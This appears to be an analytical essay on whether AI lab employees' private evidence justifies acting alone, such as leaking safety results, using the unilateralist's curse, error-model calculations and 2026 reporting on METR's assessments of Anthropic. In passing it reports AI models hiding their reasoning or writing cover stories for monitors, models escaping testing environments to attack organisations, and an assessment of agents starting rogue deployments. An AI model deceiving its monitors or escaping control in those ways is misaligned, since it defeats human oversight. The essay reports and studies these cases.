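# How far AI lab insiders' private information answers the unilateralist's curse

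## The unilateralist's curse and the insider's objection

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of groups to take a harmful step too often when any one of many well-meaning members can take it alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that it arises even when every member wants only the common good and nobody's judgment is biased. The member who acts is the one who values the action most, and the highest estimate in a group is usually too high. They concluded that each member should become less ready to act on her own judgment. Employees of the companies that develop the most capable AI models seem to be in this position, but unlike most people, they can answer that they have seen evidence others lack.

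In a hypothetical case, a researcher at one of these companies has read the internal test results for an unreleased model. They show that the reasoning the model wrote out for its human monitors often did not match how it had reached its answers. The company has said publicly that the model's behaviour is well understood. She believes the company is misleading the public, and she is thinking of publishing the results herself, against its rules. Perhaps thirty people, including her, have read the same results, and none of the others has made them public.

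Insiders can see much the same evidence, care about the same outcome and still reach opposite conclusions about a drastic step. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, written for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, and internal models that hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people checking it. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

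### How good judges produce a bad decision

Bostrom and colleagues started from the winner's curse, an older puzzle about auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth and the bidder with the highest estimate wins, so the winner tends to pay too much, even when the estimates are right on average. Bostrom and colleagues applied the same structure to people who instead want an outcome that is good for everyone.

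In the model of the unilateralist's curse, N people each consider the same initiative, a step that any one of them could take and that would affect them all. Nobody knows the initiative's true value, V*, which may be positive or negative. Each person's estimate equals V* plus an error, d, and each person acts if her estimate is above zero.

The outcome then depends on the errors in people's judgments, which can include random error and bias. Random error is as likely to be too high as too low, and its usual measure is the standard deviation. If errors follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about two-thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of zero and about 95% within two. Bias pushes judgments in one direction on average, like a bathroom scale that adds two kilos to everyone's weight. Averaging ten weighings shrinks the random error but doesn't remove the two kilos. Bostrom and colleagues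 assume that there is no bias, that everyone's errors have the same spread, and that the errors are independent, so one person's mistake gives no clue to anyone else's.

Now let the initiative be harmful, with V* below zero. A person acts wrongly only if her error is big enough to lift the estimate past zero, which means that d must exceed −V*. Write F(x) for the chance that an error comes out at x or lower. One person holds back with probability F(−V*). Since the errors are independent, the chance that all N people hold back is that number multiplied by itself N times, and the chance that at least one of them acts is whatever remains:

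1 − F(−V*)^N

If V* is −1 and the standard deviation is 1, the harm is about as large as an ordinary error. F(1) is 0.841, so a person who is the only one able to act goes wrong 15.9% of the time. The chance that at least one person goes wrong is 29.2% for two people, 40.4% for three, 49.9% for four and 57.8% for five. (Bostrom and colleagues say it passes 50% at four people, but it is still just below.) For thirty people, the number in the researcher's case, it is 99.4%. The chance rises even though each person's judgment is no worse, because a larger group has more chances for someone to make a large mistake in the wrong direction.

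Groups miss good initiatives much less often, because one volunteer is enough to act. If V* is +1, four people miss the benefit only when all four underestimate it badly enough to hold back, which happens about six times in ten thousand. The curse can coexist with the wisdom of crowds because a vote depends on the middle of the group's estimates, whereas a step that anyone can take alone depends on the highest. As a group grows, the average of its independent estimates tends to get closer to the true value, while its highest estimate tends to rise further above it. Among five people, the largest error averages about 1.2 standard deviations above zero.

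One of the paper's historical examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia, which many people there could have done in the nineteenth century. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that they could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The argument also applies to steps that are easier to reverse, since undoing a mistake still takes time and resources. It applies in reverse to groups in which any one member can block what the rest want, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can.

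### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a remedy they call the principle of conformity, under which people in such a group should become less willing to act alone, by enough to remove the curse. The name is a little misleading, because they describe three ways to follow the principle and only one involves going along with others.

The simplest remedy is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. If the five people above pooled their estimates and acted on the average, the chance of a wrong step would fall from 57.8% to 1.3%. But people who have heard all the same facts often still disagree, and sometimes the step in dispute is disclosure itself. The researcher can discuss the test results with her colleagues, but she cannot ask the public whether it would want to see them without revealing them.

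A second way, which needs no conversation, is for each person to estimate what the initiative is probably worth on the assumption that everyone else has declined to act, since her choice settles the outcome only in that case. To calculate the size of this adjustment, Bostrom and colleagues assume that true values and errors are both spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, she should then do so on any estimate above zero. If two people can act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, above 1. Four people who follow that rule take the harmful step in the earlier example 8.8% of the time instead of 49.9%. They also take beneficial steps less often. A step worth +1 goes ahead about 94% of the time, whereas without the adjustment it was almost certain to.

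That is a large discount for a small group, and it depends on knowledge that people seldom have. Everyone must know roughly how many others could act, how good the estimates are, and that the others are applying the same rule. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that the calculation is usually feasible. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the same mathematics, accepts the formal result but points out that it depends on people acting on their own estimates without making this adjustment.

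The remaining way is to keep one's belief but defer in action. The paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought." Even an arbitrary rule helps. If only the tallest person may decide, the chance of error falls back to one person's 15.9%, however large the group. A majority vote among five lowers it to 3.1%. People can also defer to a law or custom that already assigns the decision to somebody. If there is none, they can sometimes create one, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they agreed to halt recombinant DNA research until they had discussed its safety together. If a vote isn't possible, a person can guess the result and defer to that.

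Such a guess requires deciding who counts as a voter, and Bostrom and colleagues say they are undecided about this. The people who can take the step are easy to identify, but they may be few, and the step may affect millions. They concede that most officials with access to the Pentagon Papers would presumably have voted against leaking them, and suggest that counting outsiders might change the result. Their defence of the principle is modest because removing the curse could make matters worse if something else already holds people back too much.

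How much the unilateralist's curse matters depends on whether institutions can catch an individual's mistake before it does harm. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the theory but argued that in much of life institutions limit the damage. For example, a chemist whose software identifies a promising malaria drug but also flags possible side effects should still pass the drug on, because the later stages of drug development are meant to catch what she missed. The curse deserves most attention where society has not yet built such checks. Armstrong listed small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and said that future AI, unlike the AI of 2016, combines all three.

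Ten years on, some of the missing institutions have begun to appear. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reported that California's attorney general had issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI and that the Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation into safety practices there and at Anthropic. But her Fortune article still described the companies as the only ones deciding what the public learns about their safety incidents. Armstrong's condition for taking the curse seriously, a lack of oversight, is therefore largely met, but insiders give the same lack of oversight as their reason for speaking up.

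### The insider's objection

In June 2024, thirteen current and former AI lab employees made that case in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how large the risks are, and that the companies have only weak obligations to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. They argued that as long as there is no effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. They were asking for protected channels and did not offer a theory of when to act alone, but the insider's objection depends on their premise about non-public information.

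A calculation with odds shows why the objection has force. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an outsider puts odds of 1 to 4 on the claim that the company cannot reliably monitor its newest model. The researcher gave the same odds until she read a test result that is ten times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. Her odds are now 10 to 4, a probability of about 71%. She and the outsider disagree widely, though neither has made a mistake. It would be odd to tell her to move towards the outsider's figure out of modesty, since the outsider would move to hers after reading the same result.

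In the model's terms, the insider denies that the estimates are equally good. The formula 1 − F(−V*)^N treats every member of the group as drawing an error from the same distribution, but someone with much better evidence draws from a narrower one. If she has such evidence, the gap between her view and everyone else's need not mean that she has made a large error, because the others may lack her information.

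In a footnote to their working paper *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) anticipated a version of this problem. They imagined a few HIV experts who know how to make the virus spread through the air and must decide whether to publish. Outsiders cannot sensibly vote on this because they do not know the secret, and telling them would amount to publishing it. They proposed that the experts imagine that others knew the secret, and ask whether a majority of those better-informed people would want it released in the real world, where it is not widely known. This concedes a good deal to the insider, because it replaces the opinions outsiders actually hold with those they would hold if they had seen the evidence. It also relies on the insider to judge what those opinions would be.

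Some recent events favour the objection. In messages viewed by *The New York Times*, two OpenAI employees told top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to Business Standard's version of the story, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), the executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to keep the release on schedule, and the employees said no new security measures followed. Months later, the models broke out of their testing environments and attacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up, along with other organisations. The employees' warning was correct, and it drew on information that outsiders could not have had.

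That episode is some evidence, but less than it may seem. Newspapers rarely report internal warnings that come to nothing, so one vindicated warning doesn't show how often such warnings are right. The employees were also right about a fact, the poor monitoring, and they raised it with their own management. The researcher also has to be right about what will happen after publication, including whether regulators will respond, whether the company will cut its safety staff off from sensitive results, and whether rivals will learn something useful. Test results are evidence about facts like the poor monitoring but hardly any evidence about these consequences, and V*, the value of the whole step, depends on both.

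### The reply

A critic can accept everything an insider says about her evidence and still argue that she should discount her judgment, because better evidence reduces random error but not necessarily bias. Insiders may share biases because they chose to work on AI, the companies chose them, and they have spent years among colleagues with similar convictions. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. His widely read post is quoted in *A string of controversies hits OpenAI, Anthropic* (Forlini, 2026). Someone who already believes this may find almost any drastic step justified.

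In the 2016 model, a modest bias can substantially raise the risk of wrong action. If the harmful initiative's value stays at −1 and the standard deviation at 1, but everyone overrates the initiative by half a standard deviation, the chance that one person wrongly acts rises from 15.9% to 30.9%, and the chance that at least one of four people does rises from 49.9% to 77.1%. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues noted that such optimism raises the risk even for a person acting alone, and they treated it as a separate problem from the curse. An insider faces both problems at once. Bias can also favour inaction, since salary, loyalty and fear of dismissal push towards silence. If everyone underrated the same initiative by half a standard deviation, the figure for four people would fall to 24.2%. The critic therefore has to establish both that a bias exists and which way it runs.

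The critic also disputes the assumption that insiders judge independently. Insiders read the same internal reports, often have the same training and argue with the same people, so they are liable to shared error, a mistake that several people make because they have the same evidence, training or culture. If thirty people shared one error completely, they would behave like a single person, and the chance of a wrong step would fall from 99.4% to 15.9%. Shared error therefore weakens the curse in its original form, but it also defeats the remedy of pooling judgments, because combining thirty copies of the same mistake doesn't correct it. A researcher who consults five sympathetic colleagues and finds that they all agree with her may have learned little.

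Insiders' own statements offer support for both sides. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 after they allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that those who work on safety "see risks before anyone else", which is the insider's objection in brief. They also wrote that OpenAI's mission had been central to their lives, as a critic would expect of people whose work has shaped their judgment. They maintained that they had acted within the working norms of the time, while the company called the matter a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). When Nolan wrote about the case, nobody outside knew exactly what the three had shared or with whom,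 so outsiders could not tell whether they had judged well.

The same difficulty recurs throughout the dispute. If nearly everyone inside a company believes that AI is extremely dangerous, the reason may be that the evidence inside is alarming, or that people who already believed it took the jobs. The belief looks the same either way, and a researcher who holds it is no better placed than anyone else to tell which explanation is true of her. But she can be clear about whom she is comparing herself with. She can fairly claim to know more than a member of the public because she has seen the test results, but she can't claim this advantage over the other twenty-nine people who have read them, or over the executives, who very likely know things that she does not.

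## Listing what AI company staff know that others do not

Knowledge inside an AI company falls into three levels, according to how many people share it. Most of the staff know some things the public doesn't, for instance that an unreleased model exists and that colleagues already use it. A single team knows things that most of the staff don't, such as the results of one safety test. One person may also know things that the rest of her team doesn't, perhaps from an experiment she hasn't written up or a remark that an executive made to her in private.

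In the researcher's case, her whole team knows the test results. Only people who have seen the results can publish them, so everyone able to publish has that evidence. To justify being more willing to publish than her teammates, she would need evidence only she has seen or a better interpretation of the results. But any employee can resign in protest or call publicly for a halt to training, and she has better evidence than most of them because they have never read the results.

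### A lead of two and a half months

*How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, published in May 2026, estimates the value of the private information that ordinary employees have. Its author, Buck, works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation outside the companies. He imagined choosing between a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with the private information an employee there normally gets, and a crystal ball showing everything he would otherwise learn about AI over the next n months, rumours included. Judging by how much each would help him make AI go well, he estimated that he would value the two equally if the crystal ball showed him the next 2.5 months.

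The figure measures what the information is worth, not when any particular secret will come out. Some secrets become public within weeks, and others may stay hidden for good. The figure is low partly because Buck already knows so much. He reads the published research, hears the rumours and talks to company researchers all the time, and a few of them have told him things that looked like leaks of important secrets. A journalist or a member of Congress would presumably gain more from the same job. Buck called the number a guess and said he wasn't very sure of it. The median answer from the company staff he asked was similar, but he hadn't run a proper survey and hoped somebody would.

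Buck considered three kinds of information to reach the figure, and he thought safety training mattered most. Staff know far more than outsiders about how companies train their models to behave, which problems come up and how the companies deal with them. For example, outsiders know very little about how the leading companies do character training, which aims to give a model a particular personality and values, or how they combine it with the training that makes models more capable. That combination could affect whether a model learns to hide its real aims. Some employees Buck knows had moderately changed their views on the danger because of what they learned inside, while others told him it hadn't made much difference.

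Buck ranked knowledge of new models' capabilities second. This knowledge used to be very valuable. OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and it kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for ten months. Employees who knew about either model could foresee a jump in ability that outsiders could only guess at. Buck thought competition had mostly closed this gap by 2026, because companies were releasing models soon after training and testing them. Even when Anthropic held back a powerful model called Mythos, it published test results a month after its staff began using the model. Insiders also misjudge capabilities. ChatGPT's success surprised the people who had worked on it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was much better than most employees of American AI companies seem to have expected.

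Algorithms and model design came last. Buck doubted that the leading companies have many big technical secrets, because models that anyone can download are not far behind the secret ones, even though their developers have less computing power and worse data. He gave a few exceptions. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which show how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data, before DeepMind published them. OpenAI was also secretive at first about the training method behind o1, though Buck had heard that the company wrongly assumed its rivals already had it.

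An employee doesn't see everything either. Companies keep some projects from most of their own staff, and the most interesting secret may be at a competitor, in which case she learns of it only when outsiders do. Buck estimated that a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between an outside researcher like him and the company's chief executive. Nearly half of the gap could still remain between her and the chief executive, whose decisions she may be judging.

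All this counts against an employee who claims to have general foresight about AI. It counts much less against one who claims to have seen a particular thing, because the average value of what someone learns on the job is a poor guide to the value of any single document. Most of what the researcher learns at work may give her only a short head start on outsiders. But if her company never publishes the test results, outsiders would still not know them several years later.

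Buck also expected the gap to shrink in the near term, as competition pushed companies to release models faster, but thought it could grow much larger later. If one company pulls ahead because its own AI is speeding up its research, it will face less pressure to release its best models, and gossip may stop too. Each month of lead will also cover more progress. If progress doubles in speed, a 2.5-month lead covers as much as a five-month lead did before.

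### What METR saw at Anthropic

Six months later there was evidence that research at Anthropic had sped up by about that much. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier AI models, had sent staff to Anthropic to find out how far AI was accelerating the company's work. Anthropic showed these outsiders private evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November.

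METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks on the work, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They took no payment from Anthropic. They did not try the unreleased models themselves (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026), but they learned when each one had become available to most employees, which let them place those models on the same timeline as the released ones.

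METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have clear instructions and results that are easy to grade. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate drew partly on an index that combines scores on many tests. According to Bot Mutiny, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

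Scores from the unreleased models made a difference to this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and that its rate had not otherwise changed. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He thought that argument no longer worked once the internal models were included. Several other explanations were still possible. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in different ways and found that a jump followed by a more moderate acceleration, to 1.63 times the earlier rate, fitted the points quite well.

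Some well-connected outsiders had expected a much smaller speed-up. Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that AI was speeding up AI research much more than he had realised. Mowshowitz reported that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If METR was measuring the same thing, its low figure was at the top of his range. This suggests that insiders' lead was bigger than Buck's average for a whole job, at least on the pace of research.

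Mowshowitz himself was not surprised. People inside the companies had been saying loudly that their private information pointed to rapid progress, and six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times in one model's documentation. So outsiders knew the insiders' conclusion but not the evidence behind it. They also had some reason to discount it, since staff forecasts partly reflect who chooses to work at these companies.

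Outsiders still lack most of that evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and METR wrote that Anthropic removed a majority of what METR had found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it had seen, but readers have to trust its judgment about what that evidence meant.

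METR wrote in the assessment that much of the removed evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about it. METR's team was not unanimous on the main estimate, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration was due to AI. An insider who objects that "you would agree with me if you had seen what I have" is making a prediction, and here people who had seen the data did not all agree. But they disagreed mostly about the size of the acceleration, and seeing the evidence can move everyone in the same direction even if their estimates remain far apart.

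One person's experience can be even weaker evidence about the whole company. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October. Although each of them knew their own working day better than anyone else could, METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, much as it had criticised an earlier staff survey in May (METR, 2026). Brinsa's reason for the gap between 12 and 2 was that an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and that ten quick experiments may produce nothing useful.

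Companies don't always need to hide so much. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they plausibly could start a small one, but couldn't make it robust against strong countermeasures. METR wrote that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. One likely reason they hid less is that describing what agents might do helps competitors less than describing how to train better models.

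That exercise also let METR's staff see inside four companies, which an employee of one company normally could not do. But it had considerable limits. Any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and METR itself decided which removals were important enough to mention. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced some of these decisions.

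### Two versions of one report

Outsiders can rarely compare what a company published with what it wrote internally, but METR could do so for Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, one of a series in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found almost all of the public version's 186 pages meaningfully new. Readers learned about Model 2, a system Anthropic had no plans to release, so they would not have found out about it from a launch.

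They also learned about a long failure in the company's safeguards. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for chats with contractors from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. The public heard about it in August, so an employee who knew of the problem when it ended was about four months ahead, though she could not have known in April that the lead would be so short.

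The private version of the report differed from the public one mainly in how much uncertainty it expressed. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

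A difference of 0.03 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two, as Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company counts progress as dramatically accelerated when it observes or expects a rate twice the fastest it had sustained before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

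The public sentence matched the company's central estimate, so it wasn't false, but it made Anthropic sound surer than it was. This kind of private information is easy to overlook because it contains no dramatic discovery. An employee who remembered only the line about exceeding two, and forgot that the company thought its estimate was probably too high, would also have been misled.

After METR published its findings, outsiders could do more of the reasoning themselves. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. She concluded from the published text and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. She didn't need the private data to reach this conclusion, but she had to trust the colleagues who had seen it.

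### Evidence that is dangerous to share

Some evidence stays private because disclosing it could hurt people. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to tell the public and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of discovery.

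This resembles the case of the HIV experts that Bostrom and colleagues imagined. People ordinarily check whether an insider is right by looking at her evidence, but sharing it here could give attackers what they need. The companies instead published their practical conclusions that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public, that newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers did not share them, and that everyone should move to those standards sooner. The companies said they would switch their own systems by the first half of 2027.

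Publishing the conclusion without the evidence also caused problems, because people who can't see the evidence have to judge a warning by its tone and by who is giving it. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described the confusion of the preceding days. On 2 December the National Security Agency, citing private disclosures from AI companies, called for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately. The same day, it joined two other government offices in saying that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, and the price of Bitcoin plunged.

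The secret may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and they acknowledged in their statement that American laboratories were not the only ones doing such research. This weakens one argument an insider might make for acting alone, that the world will never find out unless she speaks. It also weakens an argument for silence, because others could make the same discovery anyway. Which effect matters more depends on how long defenders need to prepare, and someone who knows the mathematics may have no special knowledge of that.

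Anthropic gave a similar reason for removing evidence from METR's assessment, since details that help other developers move faster could make AI development more dangerous. The same details are also commercially valuable. Brinsa reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals on both grounds and accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. An outsider can see why nobody should publish instructions for breaking encryption, but can't tell how much of the material missing from METR's assessment was dangerous and how much was merely valuable to Anthropic. An employee who has seen the material may be able to tell. That is a substantial advantage, although the employee's view of the company will probably affect how she uses it.

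### Which private information settles a question

Important information doesn't always settle a disagreement. The gap in Anthropic's filters was important and left little to argue about, because the filters had either run on those chats or they hadn't. The cryptographic weaknesses are probably similar, since a competent mathematician who sees an attack can check whether it works. The data on Anthropic's pace of research was at least as important, but the people who studied it were still uncertain.

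More data of that kind may not help much. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports no consensus among experts on whether AI progress will speed up or level off as AI does more of the research. The experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so each side can fit new results into its own account. The paper still describes better access to such data as valuable. But an insider who has the data and feels sure where AI is heading should suspect that some of her certainty comes from her assumptions.

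An insider's private information is strongest when it concerns particular events and measurements that her company hasn't published, such as a safeguard that failed, a test result or an internal estimate that differs from the public one. Expertise can't make up for lacking this information, and outsiders may never learn it unless the company or a regulator chooses to tell them. Advance knowledge of an upcoming model is less valuable because the public will soon be able to test it. Most algorithmic secrets matter to competitors but have little bearing on safety.

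If the test was sound, the results in the researcher's case show how often the model's written reasoning failed to match the way it reached its answers, and most people who doubt the figure have simply not seen it. Her belief that the company is misleading the public goes beyond those results, because another reader of them could think "well understood" a fair summary of everything the company knows about the model, including from tests she has never seen.

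## Calculating how much better information reduces the risk of a mistake

The basic model of the unilateralist's curse gives everyone errors of the same size, but it is easy to let a better-informed person's errors be smaller. If a person's errors follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ, she wrongly favours a harmful step with probability

1 − F(−V*/σ)

where F now describes errors with a standard deviation of 1. When V* is −1 and σ is 1, the probability is the familiar 15.9%. If better evidence halves σ to 0.5, a person now has to be wrong by two standard deviations before she acts, and the probability drops to 2.3%.

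Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent observations, so an insider needs about four times as much independent evidence as the people she is comparing herself with to have half their random error. A few months of office gossip probably won't provide that much, but one document can if it answers the main question.

Better evidence also changes who is likely to make a group's mistake. Suppose five people can each take the same harmful step, and one is an insider whose errors are half the size of the others'. When exactly one of the five takes the step, that person is the insider only about 3% of the time, compared with 20% if everyone's errors were the same size. So the curse comes mostly from the worst-informed people who can act, and an insider in a mixed group has good grounds for saying that it gives her less reason for caution than it gives the others.

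The same numbers give a rough measure of how much weight her judgment deserves. Suppose the step is worth either +1 or −1. A person with ordinary errors favours it 84.1% of the time if it is good and 15.9% of the time if it is bad, so a favourable verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 5. A person with errors half as large favours it 97.7% and 2.3% of the time, which gives a ratio of about 43. Starting from even odds, a favourable verdict raises the probability that the step is good to 84% in the first case and 98% in the second. The insider's objection is therefore correct as far as it goes.

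### What a large workforce does to the advantage

Better information reduces the risk less when many people have the same good evidence. Among five people with half-sized errors, the chance that at least one takes the harmful step is 10.9%, compared with 57.8% for five people with ordinary errors. But with about 37 well-informed people the risk is back to 57.8%, and with fifty it is 68%. For the thirty readers of the researcher's test results it would be almost exactly 50%, which is far better than the 99.4% for thirty people with ordinary errors but hardly reassuring.

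The likelihood ratio also falls when any one of many insiders can come forward. If one of fifty well-informed insiders is picked in advance and says the step is worth taking, the ratio is 43. If we hear only that at least one of the fifty thinks so, it is about 1.5, because that is nearly certain if the step is good and 68% likely even if it is bad. Even odds then become a probability of only 59%. An insider who steps forward on her own usually provides only this weaker evidence. Her judgment counts for more if her estimate is far above zero rather than just above it, but she has to be able to show that.

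The more harmful the step, the larger the group that better information can offset. At V* = −1, halving everyone's errors makes up for a group about seven and a half times as large. If the step is half as harmful, it makes up for a group only about twice as large. If the step is twice as harmful, a group of fifty with ordinary errors still takes it 68% of the time, but halving their errors reduces this to about 0.16%. Good evidence therefore protects better against disasters than against mildly harmful steps. This favours the insider, since disasters matter more.

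That last figure is too optimistic to rely on because it assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, in which errors of four standard deviations hardly ever happen. People sometimes make very large errors more often than that distribution predicts. Under a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation, where very large errors are more common, halving the errors at V* = −1 offsets a group only about four times as large. None of these figures includes bias.

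Good evidence does not remove the need to discount either. If errors are half the size and everything else stays the same, the discount roughly halves. The thresholds that Bostrom and colleagues calculated for people who cannot confer fall from 0.54 to about 0.28 for two people and from 1 to about 0.51 for four.

### When insiders make the same mistake

These calculations assume that each of the fifty people errs independently. That overstates the risk of a mistake if they share errors, as the thirty people who read the researcher's test results would if the test's method was faulty.

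The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is useful here because the variances of independent errors add up. Suppose half the variance in the fifty insiders' errors comes from one mistake they all share, and the rest comes from each person's own mistakes. The chance that at least one of them takes the harmful step then falls from 68% to about 30%, about the same as for fifteen independent people.

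The value of their agreement as evidence falls much further. If the fifty made independent errors, the average of their estimates would have a standard deviation of 0.07. With half the variance shared, it is 0.36, and adding more colleagues can barely reduce it. So the group is as likely to make a mistake as fifteen independent people, but its consensus is only about as reliable as that of two. Condorcet's jury theorem, the eighteenth-century result behind much of the confidence in majority judgment, does not apply here because, as Bostrom and colleagues note, it requires uncorrelated errors.

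A second team that reached the same result with a different test would help the researcher more than another twenty readers of the first test.

### Facts and responses

So far σ has covered everything an insider might get wrong. But the value of publication depends on the facts about the model and on how the public, governments and rival companies respond, and her private information reduces only her error about the facts. She may know better than outsiders how her own managers are likely to react, but not whether a legislature will act or whether a rival will take the results as a warning or a hint.

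If the two errors are independent, the total variance is the sum of their variances. Suppose the total is 1 and errors about the facts account for 30% of it. If she knew all the facts about the model, the variance would fall to 0.7 and the standard deviation to 0.84. Her chance of wrongly taking the harmful step would fall only from 15.9% to 11.6%, which is still nearly three-quarters of what it was.

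The result depends heavily on the 30%, which is an assumption. The table gives the chance of a wrong step at V* = −1 when everyone who could act knows the facts perfectly and their remaining errors are independent.

| Share of error variance due to the facts | One person | Five people | Thirty people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 57.8% | 99.4% |
| 30% | 11.6% | 46.0% | 97.5% |
| 50% | 7.9% | 33.6% | 91.4% |
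| 75% | 2.3% | 10.9% | 49.9% |

The bottom row is the case of half-sized errors again, because halving the standard deviation removes three-quarters of the variance. An insider who claims that her evidence has halved her error therefore implies that the facts accounted for at least three-quarters of the uncertainty about the step. That could be true of a narrow decision where everyone agrees what should happen next, such as whether to tell a colleague that a safeguard is switched off. It is much harder to believe about a public disclosure meant to change what governments do.

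Adding the two errors together is a simplification. If nobody responds to publication, it might achieve nothing, and its value would then hardly depend on the facts, however alarming they are. An insider who has been right about the model may also feel that she has been right about the whole question, though she has tested her judgment on only half of it.

### Joseph Rotblat's two estimates

The physicist Joseph Rotblat realized very early that an atomic bomb might be possible, and he later decided that he had misjudged what other people would do with that knowledge. In 1939, while still in Poland, he found that a uranium atom releases spare neutrons when it splits. He recalled in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat* that his calculations showed a chain reaction could release enormous energy in less than a microsecond, and that he thought of an atomic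 bomb that February. He tried to put the idea out of his mind, but he worried that German scientists would have it too and have fewer scruples. When Germany overran Poland in September, he decided that Britain needed the bomb to deter Hitler from using one.

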